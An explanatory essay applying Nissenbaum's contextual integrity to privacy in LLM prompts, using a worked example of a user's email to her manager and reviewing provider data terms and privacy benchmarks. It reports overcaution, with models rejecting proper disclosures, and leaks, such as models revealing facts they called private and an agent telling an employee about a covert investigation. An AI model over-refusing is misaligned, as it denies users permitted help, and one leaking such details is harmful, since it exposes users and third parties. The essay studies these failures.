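# Contextual integrity and user-declared privacy preferences in LLM prompts: what counts as a leak

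## Contextual integrity and the recipients of a prompt

A prompt is the text that a person sends to a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Prompts often contain private details about the writer or other people, such as a diagnosis, a salary or a relative's money problems. The company that runs the model, called the provider, receives all of this text, and the model may then repeat any of it in an email, a web form or a request to another program. Some users specify which details must not be passed on, but many do not. Judging whether such a system leaks requires a way to distinguish a leak from an ordinary disclosure.

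Much of the research uses contextual integrity as its standard, a theory of privacy by Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech in New York. Under this theory, people have privacy when information about them travels according to the norms of the social context it belongs to. She first applied it to surveillance, arguing in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) that watching people in public violates a right to privacy because it breaks these norms.

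### The five parameters

Nissenbaum calls any passage of information from one party to another a flow. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) explains that she wanted a neutral word because "share", "collect" and "disseminate" all carry assumptions. Her theory does not favour withholding information. Tenants show landlords their finances and taxpayers report their earnings without giving up any privacy, because everyone expects these flows. A leak is therefore a disclosure to a recipient whom the applicable standard excludes, rather than any escape of data. That standard is something the user has said or, where the user has said nothing, a norm.

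Comparing a flow with a norm requires specifying five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the information type, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information passes). Nissenbaum (2015) gives the example of a mortgage application in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*. The applicant is the subject, the credit bureau is the sender, and the bank is the recipient. The information type covers the various fields of a credit report, and the transmission principle is the applicant's signed waiver. Without the waiver, the other four parameters would be the same, but the bank would have a report it should not have obtained.

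The transmission principle is the least familiar of the five, and Nissenbaum compares it to a sluicegate. Consent is the best-known example, and others are confidentiality, legal compulsion, purchase and reciprocity. She uses reciprocity to answer people who defend street cameras by saying that any passer-by could see the same thing. She replies that you can see a passer-by who sees you, but not whoever is behind the camera.

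A question about privacy is hard to answer when a parameter is left blank. Whether an assistant may pass on health information, for example, depends on whose information it is, who receives it, and on what terms. Nissenbaum cites two large survey studies in which people interpreted such incomplete descriptions differently, presumably because each reader filled the gap differently. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2024) apply the same point to language models in *Investigating Privacy Bias in Training Data of Language Models*. Changing the value of any one parameter creates a new flow, which may breach a norm that the original flow did not.

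### Where norms come from, and what breaking one means

Norms belong to contexts, which for Nissenbaum are social spheres such as healthcare, education, family life or work. Each has its own roles, activities, kinds of information and, above all, purposes, which she regretted in 2019 not having stressed enough in her earlier writing. Medical confidentiality is her standard case. Patients who fear that their records will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors, move from one doctor to another or avoid care altogether, which harms their own health and other people's. Confidentiality therefore serves the purposes of medicine as well as protecting the patient. The same reasoning can support sharing information against the patient's wishes, as when doctors report an infectious disease to public health officials.

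In contextual integrity, a context is a social sphere, not a product such as a chatbot. In 2012 the Obama White House proposed that companies respect the context in which consumers provide their data, and Nissenbaum observed that firms were interpreting "context" as their own platform, industry or business model. If the business model sets the context, then whatever the business does with the data is appropriate by definition. She argued that only interpreting context as a social sphere could constrain anyone. The problem is greater with general-purpose assistants, because the same program handles both medical questions and office email. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 papers on protecting prompts and found that more than three-quarters proposed a single method for every use. All 11 publicly available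 tools it examined also applied a single method to every use.

Nissenbaum calls a flow that breaks a norm a prima facie violation, meaning a violation on first view. Her examples are a census bureau that gives raw data to the immigration service and a priest who repeats a confession. She leaves room for the verdict to change, since otherwise the theory would rule out every useful novelty and give no grounds for criticising a bad custom. An evaluator therefore compares the new flow with the old one, considering first who gains and who loses, then ethical and political values such as fairness and autonomy, and finally whether the flow serves the purposes of the context.

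Nissenbaum gives established norms the benefit of the doubt in this comparison because she thinks they reflect a settled compromise among many interests. She concedes that critics may find this naive, since customs often survive because they suit the powerful. Her 2019 article drops the requirement to compare a new practice with an older one, which would have been hard to apply to chatbots because many digital practices have no obvious predecessor. She now thinks an evaluator can describe such a flow by its five parameters and go straight to interests, values and purposes.

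### One sentence, two flows

Suppose Maya types this into a cloud assistant: "Please write to my manager and ask for Thursdays off. I have a medical appointment every Thursday, and you can tell him that. It's for depression, which he must not find out. I can't drop to four days' pay because I'm helping my brother with his debts."

The prompt contains three kinds of detail. The weekly appointment is an authorised detail, because Maya has said that her manager may learn it for the purpose of this request. Her depression is a protected detail, because she has said he must not learn it. Her brother's debts are an unmarked detail, because she has given no instruction about them, so whether her manager may learn of them depends on norms.

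Now take the single fact that Maya's Thursday appointment is for depression, and follow it through two flows.

| Parameter | Maya to the provider | The assistant to the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Maya, as a user of the service | The assistant, writing on Maya's behalf |
| Recipient | The provider | Maya's manager |
| Subject | Maya | Maya |
| Information type | Health: treatment for depression | Health: treatment for depression |
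| Transmission principle | Maya's consent, so that the assistant can write the email | None that Maya accepts: she has forbidden it |

The subject and the information type are the same in both columns, and the wording could be too. Maya can properly tell the assistant why she sees a doctor, but the assistant leaks that information if it tells her manager. A filter that flagged the word "depression" as sensitive would treat the two flows alike and get one of them wrong. The email to the manager would also be proper if it mentioned the appointment but not the illness, because Maya has authorised the assistant to share that detail.

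Mentioning her brother's debts changes another row, the subject, because the information is about him, and nobody has asked him whether it can be shared. Whether the debts belong in the email depends on the norms of the workplace and on whether the manager needs to know about them to decide about Thursdays.

If the assistant only gives Maya a draft, she can delete the offending sentence before anyone else sees it, and the flow to her manager in the right-hand column never happens. But an assistant with access to her mailbox may send the email itself. In both cases, it makes sense to judge the text by its intended reader, since Maya asked for an email she could send without checking it for her own secrets.

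### Is this just control?

Maya's instructions look much like control over information, which is how an older theory defines privacy. Alan Westin, a professor of public law at Columbia University, defined privacy in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) as the claim of individuals, groups and institutions "to determine for themselves when, how, and to what extent" others learn about them. On this definition, one could apparently decide what counts as a leak from Maya's prompt alone, without considering the norms.

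Nissenbaum (2010) argues in *Privacy in Context* that the right to privacy is a right to appropriate flow of personal information, not a right to control that information or restrict access to it. She treats control by the subject as one transmission principle among many, and thinks Westin's tradition has mistaken this one aspect of the right for the whole.

This disagreement matters for prompts. If privacy were the subject's control over information, Maya could give permission to share that she has depression, but not to share her brother's debts, because she is only the sender of that information. A user who marks two details out of thirty as private has not thereby released the other twenty-eight, and a theory built on the user's choices gives little guidance about those. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, also objected that notice-and-consent systems assume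 people can understand all the relevant facts when they agree, which is doubtful for someone clicking through a chatbot's terms.

Maya's marks still matter. Nissenbaum calls control an important transmission principle, as long as one specifies which actors and which information it concerns. She allows that the designers of an app for friends might justifiably make the subject's consent the transmission principle for everything. Maya's marks are as specific as Nissenbaum asks, since they name a recipient and a type of information and set the condition for that flow. A mark can therefore supply the value of one parameter in contextual integrity, with norms covering whatever the user left open.

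### Who receives the text

"The provider" in the table is a simplification, because several parties may see what Maya typed. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic describe these parties in their terms for personal accounts. This section uses the terms as they stood in the second half of 2026.

The first recipients of a prompt are the systems of the provider and its contractors. OpenAI stores content on its own machines and those of service providers in the United States and elsewhere, and says it shares only the minimum these service providers need.

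People read some prompts as well. OpenAI lets a limited number of authorised staff and contractors open user content to investigate abuse or security incidents, give support or fix faults, handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, human reviewers, some of whom work for contractors, read a portion of chats. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before contractors see them, but it keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. Turning off the Keep Activity setting stops review for improving Google's services, but not for safety. At Anthropic, by contrast, employees cannot read conversations unless the user agrees to share them as feedback or the company needs to enforce its usage policy.

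Providers may also use prompts for training, which means building or improving a model with the text. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, consumer chats may be used for training by default until the user opts out. Even after opting out, a user who clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down may release the entire conversation for training. Business accounts are excluded by default, so it could matter whether Maya used her own account or her employer's. Anthropic trains on consumer chats if the user allows it. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms*, it keeps the data for five years in that case and for 30 days otherwise.

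Training fits awkwardly into the five parameters. A data set is not an actor, so the recipient is still the provider, which already had the text, but the use has changed. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add use as a sixth parameter, and in 2019 Nissenbaum wrote that she was increasingly persuaded. Without that parameter, a restriction on use has to go into the transmission principle, as in the table's "so that the assistant can write the email".

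Training might also let strangers extract Maya's words from the model. This is a separate problem with its own literature. Ganesh and colleagues exclude it from prompt privacy, which they limit to the user's query, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu distinguish it from the question of which flows a model treats as appropriate.

Connected tools are a newer kind of recipient. An assistant that can search a calendar or book an appointment has to send some information to the company that runs the calendar or booking site. Anthropic rewrote its privacy policy in July 2026 partly to describe this. As quoted in PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*, the policy lets Claude send a user's inputs, its own outputs and instructions to outside services, and Anthropic disclaims responsibility for what those services do with them. Google similarly says that third-party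 services handle the data under their own policies.

The last recipients are the people the model writes to, such as Maya's manager. The provider's terms help little here because they cover what the company may do with the text, not what a manager should learn. Google does warn that Gemini can make mistakes when it carries out tasks, such as unexpectedly sharing data with third parties.

OpenAI says it does not share conversations with advertisers, and Google says it does not currently use Gemini chats to show ads. But governments can be recipients, since Google processes chats to comply with legal requests.

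These documents establish where text may go, but not that it should go there, for the reason Nissenbaum gave about business models. Google and OpenAI both tell users not to enter confidential or sensitive material that they would not want a reviewer to see. This is sensible advice, but it also leaves users responsible for protecting themselves from review. If a contractor reads Maya's prompt, Maya bears some risk of exposure, though less if nothing in the text identifies her, and other users benefit if the reviewer catches a harmful answer. The practice is less fair if it depends on her finding the right setting. Review could also work against the purpose of using an assistant, because people who hold back facts may get worse help, much as patients do when they lie to their doctors. It is not obvious whether the benefits outweigh the harms, and the answer could differ between reviewing a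 sample for safety and keeping it for three years to improve a product.

### What chatbot users accept

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey experiment on which information flows people regard as appropriate, with 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. Each participant read 30 short scenarios in which somebody received their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied seven features of the scenarios, including the recipient (a hospital, a big technology company, a government agency, an insurer, two kinds of university researcher or a charity), the purpose, the topic of the conversations and whether the user had consented. Participants rated each scenario from 0 to 100 for how appropriate it was and how much it would concern them, which gave 9,000 ratings on each scale.

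They disliked nearly all of it, rating appropriateness at 37.6 on average and concern at 67.3. Surprisingly, the recipient made no detectable difference. A big technology company scored about 1.3 points higher than a hospital on appropriateness and an insurer 0.3 points higher, and neither gap was statistically significant. Purpose, topic and the recipient's country had no significant effect either. The conditions of transfer did have significant effects, though small ones. Compared with asking users in advance, collecting their data without their knowledge lowered appropriateness ratings by about 4 points. Leaving in personally identifying information lowered them by 2 points, and not anonymising the conversations lowered them by a little over 1 point. With a hospital as the recipient, and with consent, anonymisation and the removal of identifying details all in place, the model's estimate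 of appropriateness was only about 41.

This is weaker evidence than it appears against Nissenbaum's claim that recipients matter. Every scenario involved passing stored chats on to an institution with which the participant had no stated relationship, and random assignment produced odd pairings of recipient and purpose, such as a hospital that wants the chats to personalise advertising. The analysis estimated each factor's average effect, so if people accept a hospital that uses chats to assess mental health but reject one that uses them to personalise advertising, the two reactions could cancel out. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot isolate more complex flows of this kind, and that they are more likely to have missed real effects than to have found false ones.

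On the provider's side of Maya's case, the results suggest that users don't want their chats shared even for good causes, and that a respectable recipient does little to change their minds. Participants were also reluctant to give a chatbot access to their email in return for more personalised answers, with willingness averaging 16.6 out of 100. Prompts like Maya's are not rare, since 47 per cent said they had used ChatGPT for health or wellness advice and about 27 per cent for mental health support. The survey has no bearing on whether her manager may hear about the depression or her brother's debts, because no scenario had the model writing to someone the user knows.

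## Judging a prompt in which the user has marked nothing

Maya gave no instruction about her brother's debts, and many users give no privacy instructions at all. An evaluator must then find the applicable norm, but nobody has written these norms down in a form a program could look up. Researchers have used four substitutes: lists of personal-data types, laws, surveys of what people find acceptable, and task necessity, or whether the recipient needs a detail to do what the user asked.

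### Lists, laws and surveys

The simplest substitute is a list of sensitive types of data, such as names, account numbers and diagnoses. Microsoft's Presidio, a widely used redaction tool, searches text for patterns that match names, email addresses and similar identifiers. It finds these well but ignores who will receive the text and why. *Protecting Users From Themselves* (Ngong, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to find their tax forms. The chatbot may need the customer's social security number, yet almost any list would flag it. Lists also miss facts that have no fixed form. If a user asks for job advice for a friend called Mark who has just lost his job at Google, a pattern search can remove the name but would miss the layoff.

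Laws are more specific. They often name a sender, a recipient and the conditions for a transfer, so they fit Nissenbaum's five parameters fairly well. PrivaCI-Bench (Li et al., 2025) is a benchmark, or standard set of test cases, for whether models comply with the law, and other researchers have tested models against HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. But Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, point out that a legal act can still breach a norm, as when someone photographs a stranger on a train. Many privacy laws also bind only certain institutions. HIPAA applies to hospitals and insurers, but not to a colleague who hears about a diagnosis and repeats it. A model could therefore do well on legal cases and still reveal too much in an email to somebody's manager.

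Surveys can identify privacy expectations that no law covers. ConfAIde, a benchmark from 2023, borrowed a method from Kirsten Martin and Nissenbaum in which people rate statements that an actor collects a type of information for a particular use. It also contains 270 stories in which one person knows another's secret and has a reason to tell a third person. At the time, GPT-4 revealed private information in 39 per cent of cases and ChatGPT in 57 per cent. *From Black and White to Gray*, a retrospective by one of ConfAIde's authors, reports that in 51 per cent of the errors the model acknowledged that the information was private and then revealed it anyway. In another 38 per cent, it wrongly assumed that the recipient already knew.

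Those figures are now out of date. In *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, Yi, Suciu and colleagues (2025) extended ConfAIde with cases where sharing is proper, and asked three models from early 2025 whether each disclosure was acceptable. At least 99 per cent of the disclosures the models approved were proper. The models now erred towards caution, rejecting about a quarter of the proper disclosures. However, this doesn't show that the same models would have kept secrets when writing emails, which is harder than answering yes or no.

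Survey answers can also be a poor guide to what is right. For example, patients may well dislike the reporting of infectious diseases, even though it serves the purposes of medicine. ConfAIde's statements also specified only the type of information, the actor and the use. Martin and Nissenbaum had deliberately left out the other parameters to make their survey easier to read, and said that a full application of the theory would need all five.

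### Task necessity

Ngong and colleagues developed task necessity for what a user sends to a chatbot. They treat the chatbot as an untrusted recipient and adopt a single transmission principle, that the user should share only what is essential to get the answer. An evaluator works out what the user wants, finds the sensitive details in the prompt, and sorts them into essential and non-essential. The prompt passes if every sensitive detail in it is essential. An irrelevant remark about the weather is harmless because it isn't sensitive.

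Their main example is a prompt from Jane, a single parent of two who has just learned that she has diabetes and is looking for affordable treatment options. They class the diabetes as essential, and her name, her family and the word "affordable" as non-essential. Their suggested rewrite asks for advice on managing a health condition and finding treatment options for diabetes. This hides Jane's money worries, but it also changes her question, since treatments she can't afford are of little use to her. What counts as essential depends on how the evaluator describes the task. Her budget is essential if the task is to find treatments that Jane can use, but not if it is simply to find treatments for diabetes.

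To find out how often real prompts contain unnecessary details, the researchers used ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. From more than 90,000 conversations they kept 11,305 that consisted of a single exchange and were between 25 and 2,500 words long. They then used a language model as a judge to identify the user's purpose, the sensitive details and whether the purpose required them. The judge found potential violations in about 8,000 conversations. The researchers concentrated on the 2,849 conversations, or 25.2 per cent of the 11,305, in which the judge could both identify a main purpose and separate the necessary details from the unnecessary ones. One user had asked about the likely outcomes of a run and included the time, the place and the names of two companions. Another had wanted to add up some medical costs and named an acquaintance whose son had type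 1 diabetes.

The 25.2 per cent figure is not a good estimate of how many people overshare. The researchers narrowed the set partly to save computing costs, and the looser count would give about 70 per cent. They checked the judge's results by hand and report few errors, but give no error rate. By either count, though, unnecessary personal details were common in these prompts.

Ngong and colleagues also built a tool that runs on the user's computer, applies this test and suggests a rewritten prompt. They first interviewed six people at their own institution about mock-ups of it. The participants had believed that keeping their prompts vague protected them, but many became more worried once they saw how much an indirect remark could reveal. Most wanted the tool to propose a rewrite, as long as they could make the final changes themselves.

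In a second study, 24 participants compared 20 ShareGPT prompts with the tool's rewrites. About 76 per cent preferred the rewrites, all agreed that the non-essential details were gone, and about 86 per cent thought the essential ones remained. These percentages fit 21 respondents better than 24, since 16 out of 21 is 76.2 per cent. About 90 per cent agreed with most or all of the judge's sorting. So the test seems to match what ordinary readers think, at least about other people's prompts. The people who wrote those prompts might have disagreed. The judge's list of violations includes a request for a Valentine's poem for the user's wife that would mention their baby daughter by name, and it's hard to see how anyone could write that poem without personal details.

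In a small comparison on 20 prompts, the tool, which judges details by necessity, did better than Presidio, which uses a list. Both scored about 0.7 for privacy, but the tool scored 1.0 for preserving what the user wanted and Presidio scored 0.89. The judge applied the researchers' own idea of what is essential, which probably helped their tool.

The test is of little use when a task requires the exact text, such as translating a legal document, because every detail is then essential. A worse problem is that it doesn't evaluate the task itself. If a priest asks an assistant to write up a parishioner's confession for the local newspaper, the confession passes the test because it is essential to the article, but a priest repeating a confession is one of Nissenbaum's own examples of a violation.

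### When the same fact is needed in one task and improper in another

Necessity can also be applied to what an assistant tells other people. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) does this for assistants that store facts from earlier conversations and use them in later ones. Its benchmark contains ten invented people, each with about 147 facts and about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or writing to a landlord. One of them, Douglas Perry, has mild high blood pressure and earns $72,000 a year. His income belongs in a message to his financial adviser and his blood pressure in a message booking a check-up with his doctor, but neither fact belongs in the other message, so no single list of forbidden types of information would work for both.

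GPT-5 labelled which facts belong in which message. The researchers had it play three kinds of people from Westin's privacy surveys: the privacy fundamentalist, the pragmatist and the unconcerned. It judged each pair of fact and task ten times in each role, and a label counted only if all three roles agreed. The average task had about 7 facts to share, 84 to withhold and 56 that the benchmark does not score. The standard therefore combines necessity with surveyed opinion, with a model in place of the respondents. Excluding the disputed pairs is sensible because people differ about them, but it limits the scores to the easier cases.

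The benchmark reports two rates. For the violation rate, the researchers take every fact that the model should withhold in at least one task, and count it as leaked if the model ever reveals it in such a task. They usually have the model write each message five times. If a model has probability *p* of revealing a fact each time it writes, the chance that it does so at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, so a 5 per cent chance per attempt becomes about 23 per cent over five attempts. The coverage rate, which the original paper calls completeness, is the share of necessary facts that a message includes, averaged over tasks. Both rates are needed because a model that reveals nothing would have no violations but would be useless.

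The violation rate grows with use. For GPT-5 it was 0.1 per cent after one task, 9.6 per cent after 40 tasks, and 25.1 per cent when the model wrote each of those messages five times. The leaked facts were often specific details related to the subject. In examples from GPT-5 and Qwen-3 32B, a message to a benefits coordinator gave the case number of the user's divorce, and one to an emergency room gave the amount of a withheld bonus. GPT-5 usually chose the relevant area of life but shared too much from it. When writing to a financial aid office, it shared 81.7 per cent of the necessary financial facts and also leaked 14.3 per cent of the improper ones. Stricter privacy instructions reduced both the leaks and the coverage of necessary facts.

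Two reports have scored newer models. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a paper on training assistants to respect context, tested several in June. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's October report on a model that runs on consumer hardware, compares that model with two others of similar size.

| Model | Violation rate | Coverage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% | Mireshghallah and colleagues |
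| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% | Mireshghallah and colleagues |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% | Mireshghallah and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.7% | 60.1% | *PrivacyAlign* |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.1% | 53.0% | *Muse Glimmer 30B* |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 26.4% | 64.8% | *Muse Glimmer 30B* |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 53.4% | 66.9% | *Muse Glimmer 30B* |

Only rows from the same source are safe to compare, because the three teams used different LLM judges and the *PrivacyAlign* team also had to make new labels. Within each source, the model with the fewest violations also has the lowest coverage, or close to it, which suggests that some of the apparent discretion is just brevity. The lowest violation rate in any of these reports is 2.6 per cent, which *PrivacyAlign* gives for GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 also made the labels, so it was partly graded against its own judgements, as the paper warns.

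Training can greatly raise or lower these rates. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that a small model leaked about 26 per cent of the relevant facts after 48 tasks, and that a new training method kept this below 5 per cent. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that further training a model to be helpful may lead it to disclose stored facts without being asked, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

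### Are any of these norms?

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that none of these substitutes is a norm in Nissenbaum's sense. They reviewed nine works that apply her theory to language models, including ConfAIde and Ngong's study, and found that all nine used something else in place of norms. None included Nissenbaum's further step of asking whether a flow that breaks a norm might still be justified.

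They object to using data types because contextual integrity is a test of whole information flows, and the type of information is only one of a flow's five parameters. They object to surveys because a preference belongs to an individual, whereas a norm serves a social purpose and may go against what some individuals want. They accept surveys only as a starting point for finding norms. They see necessity as data minimisation, the principle of sharing as little as possible, which Nissenbaum does not equate with privacy.

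People tell their friends many things that the friends don't need to know, and doing so is a large part of what friendship is for. Most letters between friends would fail a test that allowed only necessary facts. That test suits an office much better, because managers are often supposed to learn only what they need for a decision. In contextual integrity, need can be the transmission principle of a particular context. The necessity test agrees with the norm in those contexts, but it is a mistake to apply it to all of them.

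In practice, an evaluator with thousands of emails to judge has to use some standard. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu want researchers, government representatives and industry to deliberate about norms, which might settle some common cases but can't be done for every prompt. Ngong and colleagues openly call the choice of norms an unsolved problem and describe their own definition as drawing on the theory. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also say that the earlier work is not obsolete, and that parts of the framework can be useful outside the theory, provided that researchers don't claim to be measuring privacy as Nissenbaum defines it. This seems fair, because a report that "the email contained two sensitive details that the recipient did not need" can be true and useful even if the norm remains open to argument.

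### Filling in missing facts

Even a perfect set of norms would leave some cases undecided, because the evaluator may not know enough about the flow. Yi and colleagues, most of them at Google, studied this problem with the extended ConfAIde and a similar extension of PrivacyLens, a benchmark that describes each flow by its five parameters. In one case, an insurance agent sends a coworker her clients' insurance information in a direct message on Slack, a workplace chat program. The benchmark labels this inappropriate, but Gemini 2.5 Pro approved it on the assumption that the company allowed Slack for such information and had the usual security in place. The opposite verdict would be just as reasonable under different assumptions, for example that the coworker had no business reason to see the information.

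Yi and colleagues found that in many of the errors, the model's reasoning was sensible but rested on facts that the description didn't contain. Two of the researchers read the explanations for 120 PrivacyLens cases and sorted the assumptions into nine kinds. The most common were about whether the information was private at all (79 cases), whether the channel was suitable (49), whether such sharing was standard practice (29) and whether the subject had consented (23).

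Small changes to the instructions also affected the verdicts. When the researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to consider privacy norms, the share of proper disclosures it approved on the extended ConfAIde fell from 75 to 33 per cent. Its approvals could hardly have become more accurate, because 99 per cent were already correct before the change.

The researchers then added facts to the descriptions. Neutral background, such as what an alumnus had won an award for, made little difference. Facts aimed at one of the nine kinds of assumption helped most, raising precision (the share of approvals that were correct) by up to 13.3 per cent and recall (the share of proper disclosures approved) by up to 22.3 per cent. They also made the models less sensitive to the wording of the question. When the six authors labelled 180 pairs of cases themselves, they too disagreed less about the versions with added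 facts.

These gains are probably larger than an assistant would get by asking its user. A model wrote the added facts, under instructions to make proper cases look more proper and improper ones more improper. Real answers can point either way or leave the case just as unclear. An assistant would also find it hard to know what to ask, because facts about an assumption the model had not mentioned helped about as much as facts about one it had. Still, the study gives evaluators a good reason to allow a third verdict, "undecided", for cases that depend on a fact nobody has supplied. Scoring such a case as "leak" or "no leak" would only measure whose guess matched the label.

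### The debts of Maya's brother

Suppose that the assistant's email tells Maya's manager about the debts as her reason for not accepting a pay cut.

The answer from a list of data types depends on who wrote the list. Ngong and colleagues also tried a fixed list that included a person's financial condition, so it would flag the debts. A search for names and numbers would find nothing, since Maya gives neither her brother's name nor the amount. Each method would give the same verdict for the provider as for the manager.

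The law is unlikely to help. American financial-privacy law mainly binds banks and other financial institutions, not a woman writing to her manager about her brother. The email would probably pass a test of legal compliance, but only because no rule applies to it.

A survey could ask people about this case, but it would have to be worded carefully. A statement modeled on ConfAIde's would describe a manager collecting information about debts to decide on working hours. Most respondents would presumably imagine the employee's own debts rather than a relative's.

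Task necessity gives the clearest answer. The manager has to know that Maya wants Thursdays off and can't accept a pay cut, because both affect what he can offer. He doesn't need to know about her debts. Mentioning them might make him more sympathetic, but the email can make the request without them. By the same test, Maya told the provider more than she had to, since "I can't afford a pay cut" would have produced the same email.

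The test also fits the context here, because a manager deciding on working hours is normally entitled to the facts that bear on the decision but not to the finances of an employee's relatives. The assistant should mention the pay and leave out the debts, and an evaluator can count including them as a leak. This verdict is less secure than the one about Maya's depression, which rests on her own words. It could change if her brother had agreed to the disclosure and her employer had a hardship scheme that required the reason, but neither fact is in the prompt.

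## Applying protected and authorised marks

An evaluator has much less to work out about Maya's depression than about her brother's debts, because she has said who must not learn of it. The evaluator therefore doesn't need to consult a survey, a law or a list of data types. A user's mark should take priority over the norm for the recipient and purpose that the mark covers, and the norm should apply to everything else.

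### Three sets of details

For a given recipient and purpose, such as Maya's manager and the request for Thursdays off, each detail in her prompt belongs to exactly one of three sets.

| Set | What the user has said | Disclosing the detail | Leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | This recipient must not learn it | A leak, even if it would help the task | Correct |
| Authorised | This recipient may learn it for this purpose | Not a leak | Possibly over-removal |
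| Unmarked | Nothing | A leak if the norm excludes this recipient | Over-removal if the task needed it |

The rule for protected details is strict. Mentioning the depression might help Maya, since her manager could be more sympathetic to an illness than to an unexplained appointment. But she presumably knew that when she wrote the prompt, and unlike the assistant, she knows her manager. Revealing too much is also harder to correct than revealing too little. *InferPriv* (2026), a benchmark for what recipients can work out from an assistant's replies, treats a disclosure as irreversible once the recipient has learned the fact. If an email says too little, Maya can usually send another. When a task can't be done without a protected detail, the assistant should tell her so and let her choose.

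Benchmark designers have handled this conflict in two ways. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) avoids it. Its test set, PrivacyBench, has 986 sequences of tasks in which an agent (a model that acts through tools) handles a user's email, calendar and notes. Each sensitive fact has an "allow-set" of people who may know it, and disclosing it to anyone else counts as a failure. The researchers checked that an agent could complete every task without such a disclosure. *POLAR-Bench* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) creates conflicts on purpose. In one kind of case, the task is to put forward the most suitable candidate, but the policy forbids revealing the attribute that decides the choice. The model has to work out whether the task or the policy takes priority, but its privacy score falls with every protected detail it reveals, however useful.

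An agent can complete a task and still break privacy limits. Staab and colleagues tested an agent called OpenClaw and found 87 privacy failures in 240 steps, 67 of them on steps where the agent had done what the user asked. In one case, it scheduled a meeting to dismiss an employee and told that employee about a covert investigation.

The main risk with authorised details is that the evaluator counts them as leaks. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), a study of agents that message one another, therefore reports two figures. "Raw leakage" covers every sensitive detail the researchers detected, and "policy-filtered leakage" leaves out disclosures that the scenario's policy explicitly authorised. Only the second figure measures leaks in the sense used here. Under the first, Maya's assistant would lose marks for mentioning her appointment.

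Marks don't have to match anyone's idea of what is sensitive. *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* (2026) tests models on invented user profiles with 26 fields, covering identity, contact details, health and lifestyle. A policy marks each field as accessible or denied. Some policies are random, so one could deny access to a hobby and allow access to a diagnosis, and a model that protected only the fields usually considered sensitive would do badly on them.

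A user who says nothing about sharing a detail has neither permitted nor prohibited it. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) applies a similar rule to assistants with long memories. Its judges mark a disclosure as inappropriate if the task did not need it or if the recipient was explicitly unauthorised, but not merely because authorisation was unresolved. Zheng and colleagues instead sort the facts in each case into task-relevant, protected and other. This resembles the division above, but "task-relevant" describes what the recipient needs rather than what the user has permitted. Sharing an "other" detail affects neither their privacy score nor their utility score, so Maya's assistant could tell her manager all about her brother's debts without penalty.

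### The procedure, applied to Maya's prompt

For each detail, recipient and purpose, an evaluator can ask three questions in order.

1. Has the user said that this recipient must not learn the detail? If so, disclosing it is a leak.
2. If not, has the user said that this recipient may learn it for this purpose? If so, and if the detail is about the user, disclosing it is not a leak. The evaluator checks instead whether leaving it out harmed the request.
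3. In all other cases, does the norm allow this recipient to learn the detail? If not, disclosing it is a leak. If the answer depends on a fact that nobody has supplied, the verdict is "undecided".

Maya's prompt contains five details, and two recipients may learn them.

| Detail | Manager, for the request | Provider, for writing the email |
|---|---|---|
| She wants Thursdays off | Authorised: no leak, and the email is useless without it | Unmarked: no leak |
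| She has a medical appointment every Thursday | Authorised: no leak | Unmarked: no leak |
| The appointment is for depression | Protected: leak | Unmarked: no leak |
| She can't accept a pay cut | Unmarked: no leak, because it affects what he can offer | Unmarked: no leak |
| She is helping her brother with his debts | Unmarked: leak, because he doesn't need to know | Unmarked: undecided |

Every entry in the provider's column is unmarked because Maya said nothing about the provider. She typed the details herself so that the assistant could write the email, and people are ordinarily allowed to explain their own affairs to get help. Her consent is the transmission principle, and it covers writing the email. Training a model on the text would be a different purpose and would need its own verdict.

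Maya chose to include her own depression, though a strict test of task necessity would exclude it as well, since an assistant that had never heard of it could not reveal it. Her brother did not choose to have his debts mentioned. The harm to him is slight if nothing in the account identifies him, but greater if a reviewer could connect the text with a particular family. The prompt doesn't show which is the case, so the verdict is "undecided".

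### A mark needs a recipient

Suppose Maya had written only "keep my depression private" in a request for an email to her manager. She would most likely mean that he must not find out, but she might also mean that the provider must not know, or that neither may. Whether there is a leak depends on which she meant. If the mark excludes only the manager, the assistant can still keep to it by writing a discreet email. If it excludes the provider, the leak occurs when Maya sends the prompt, because her request for secrecy reveals her depression. An evaluator who read only the email would miss that leak, because the email itself could be faultless.

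The model cannot honour a mark of that kind, because the text has already left Maya's side by the time the model receives it. Only software on her side could apply the mark, by editing the prompt before it is sent. *Profile-DP* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. Each fact in a user's stored profile is labelled shared or withheld, and a program on the user's side replaces or deletes the withheld facts before the text reaches a hosted model.

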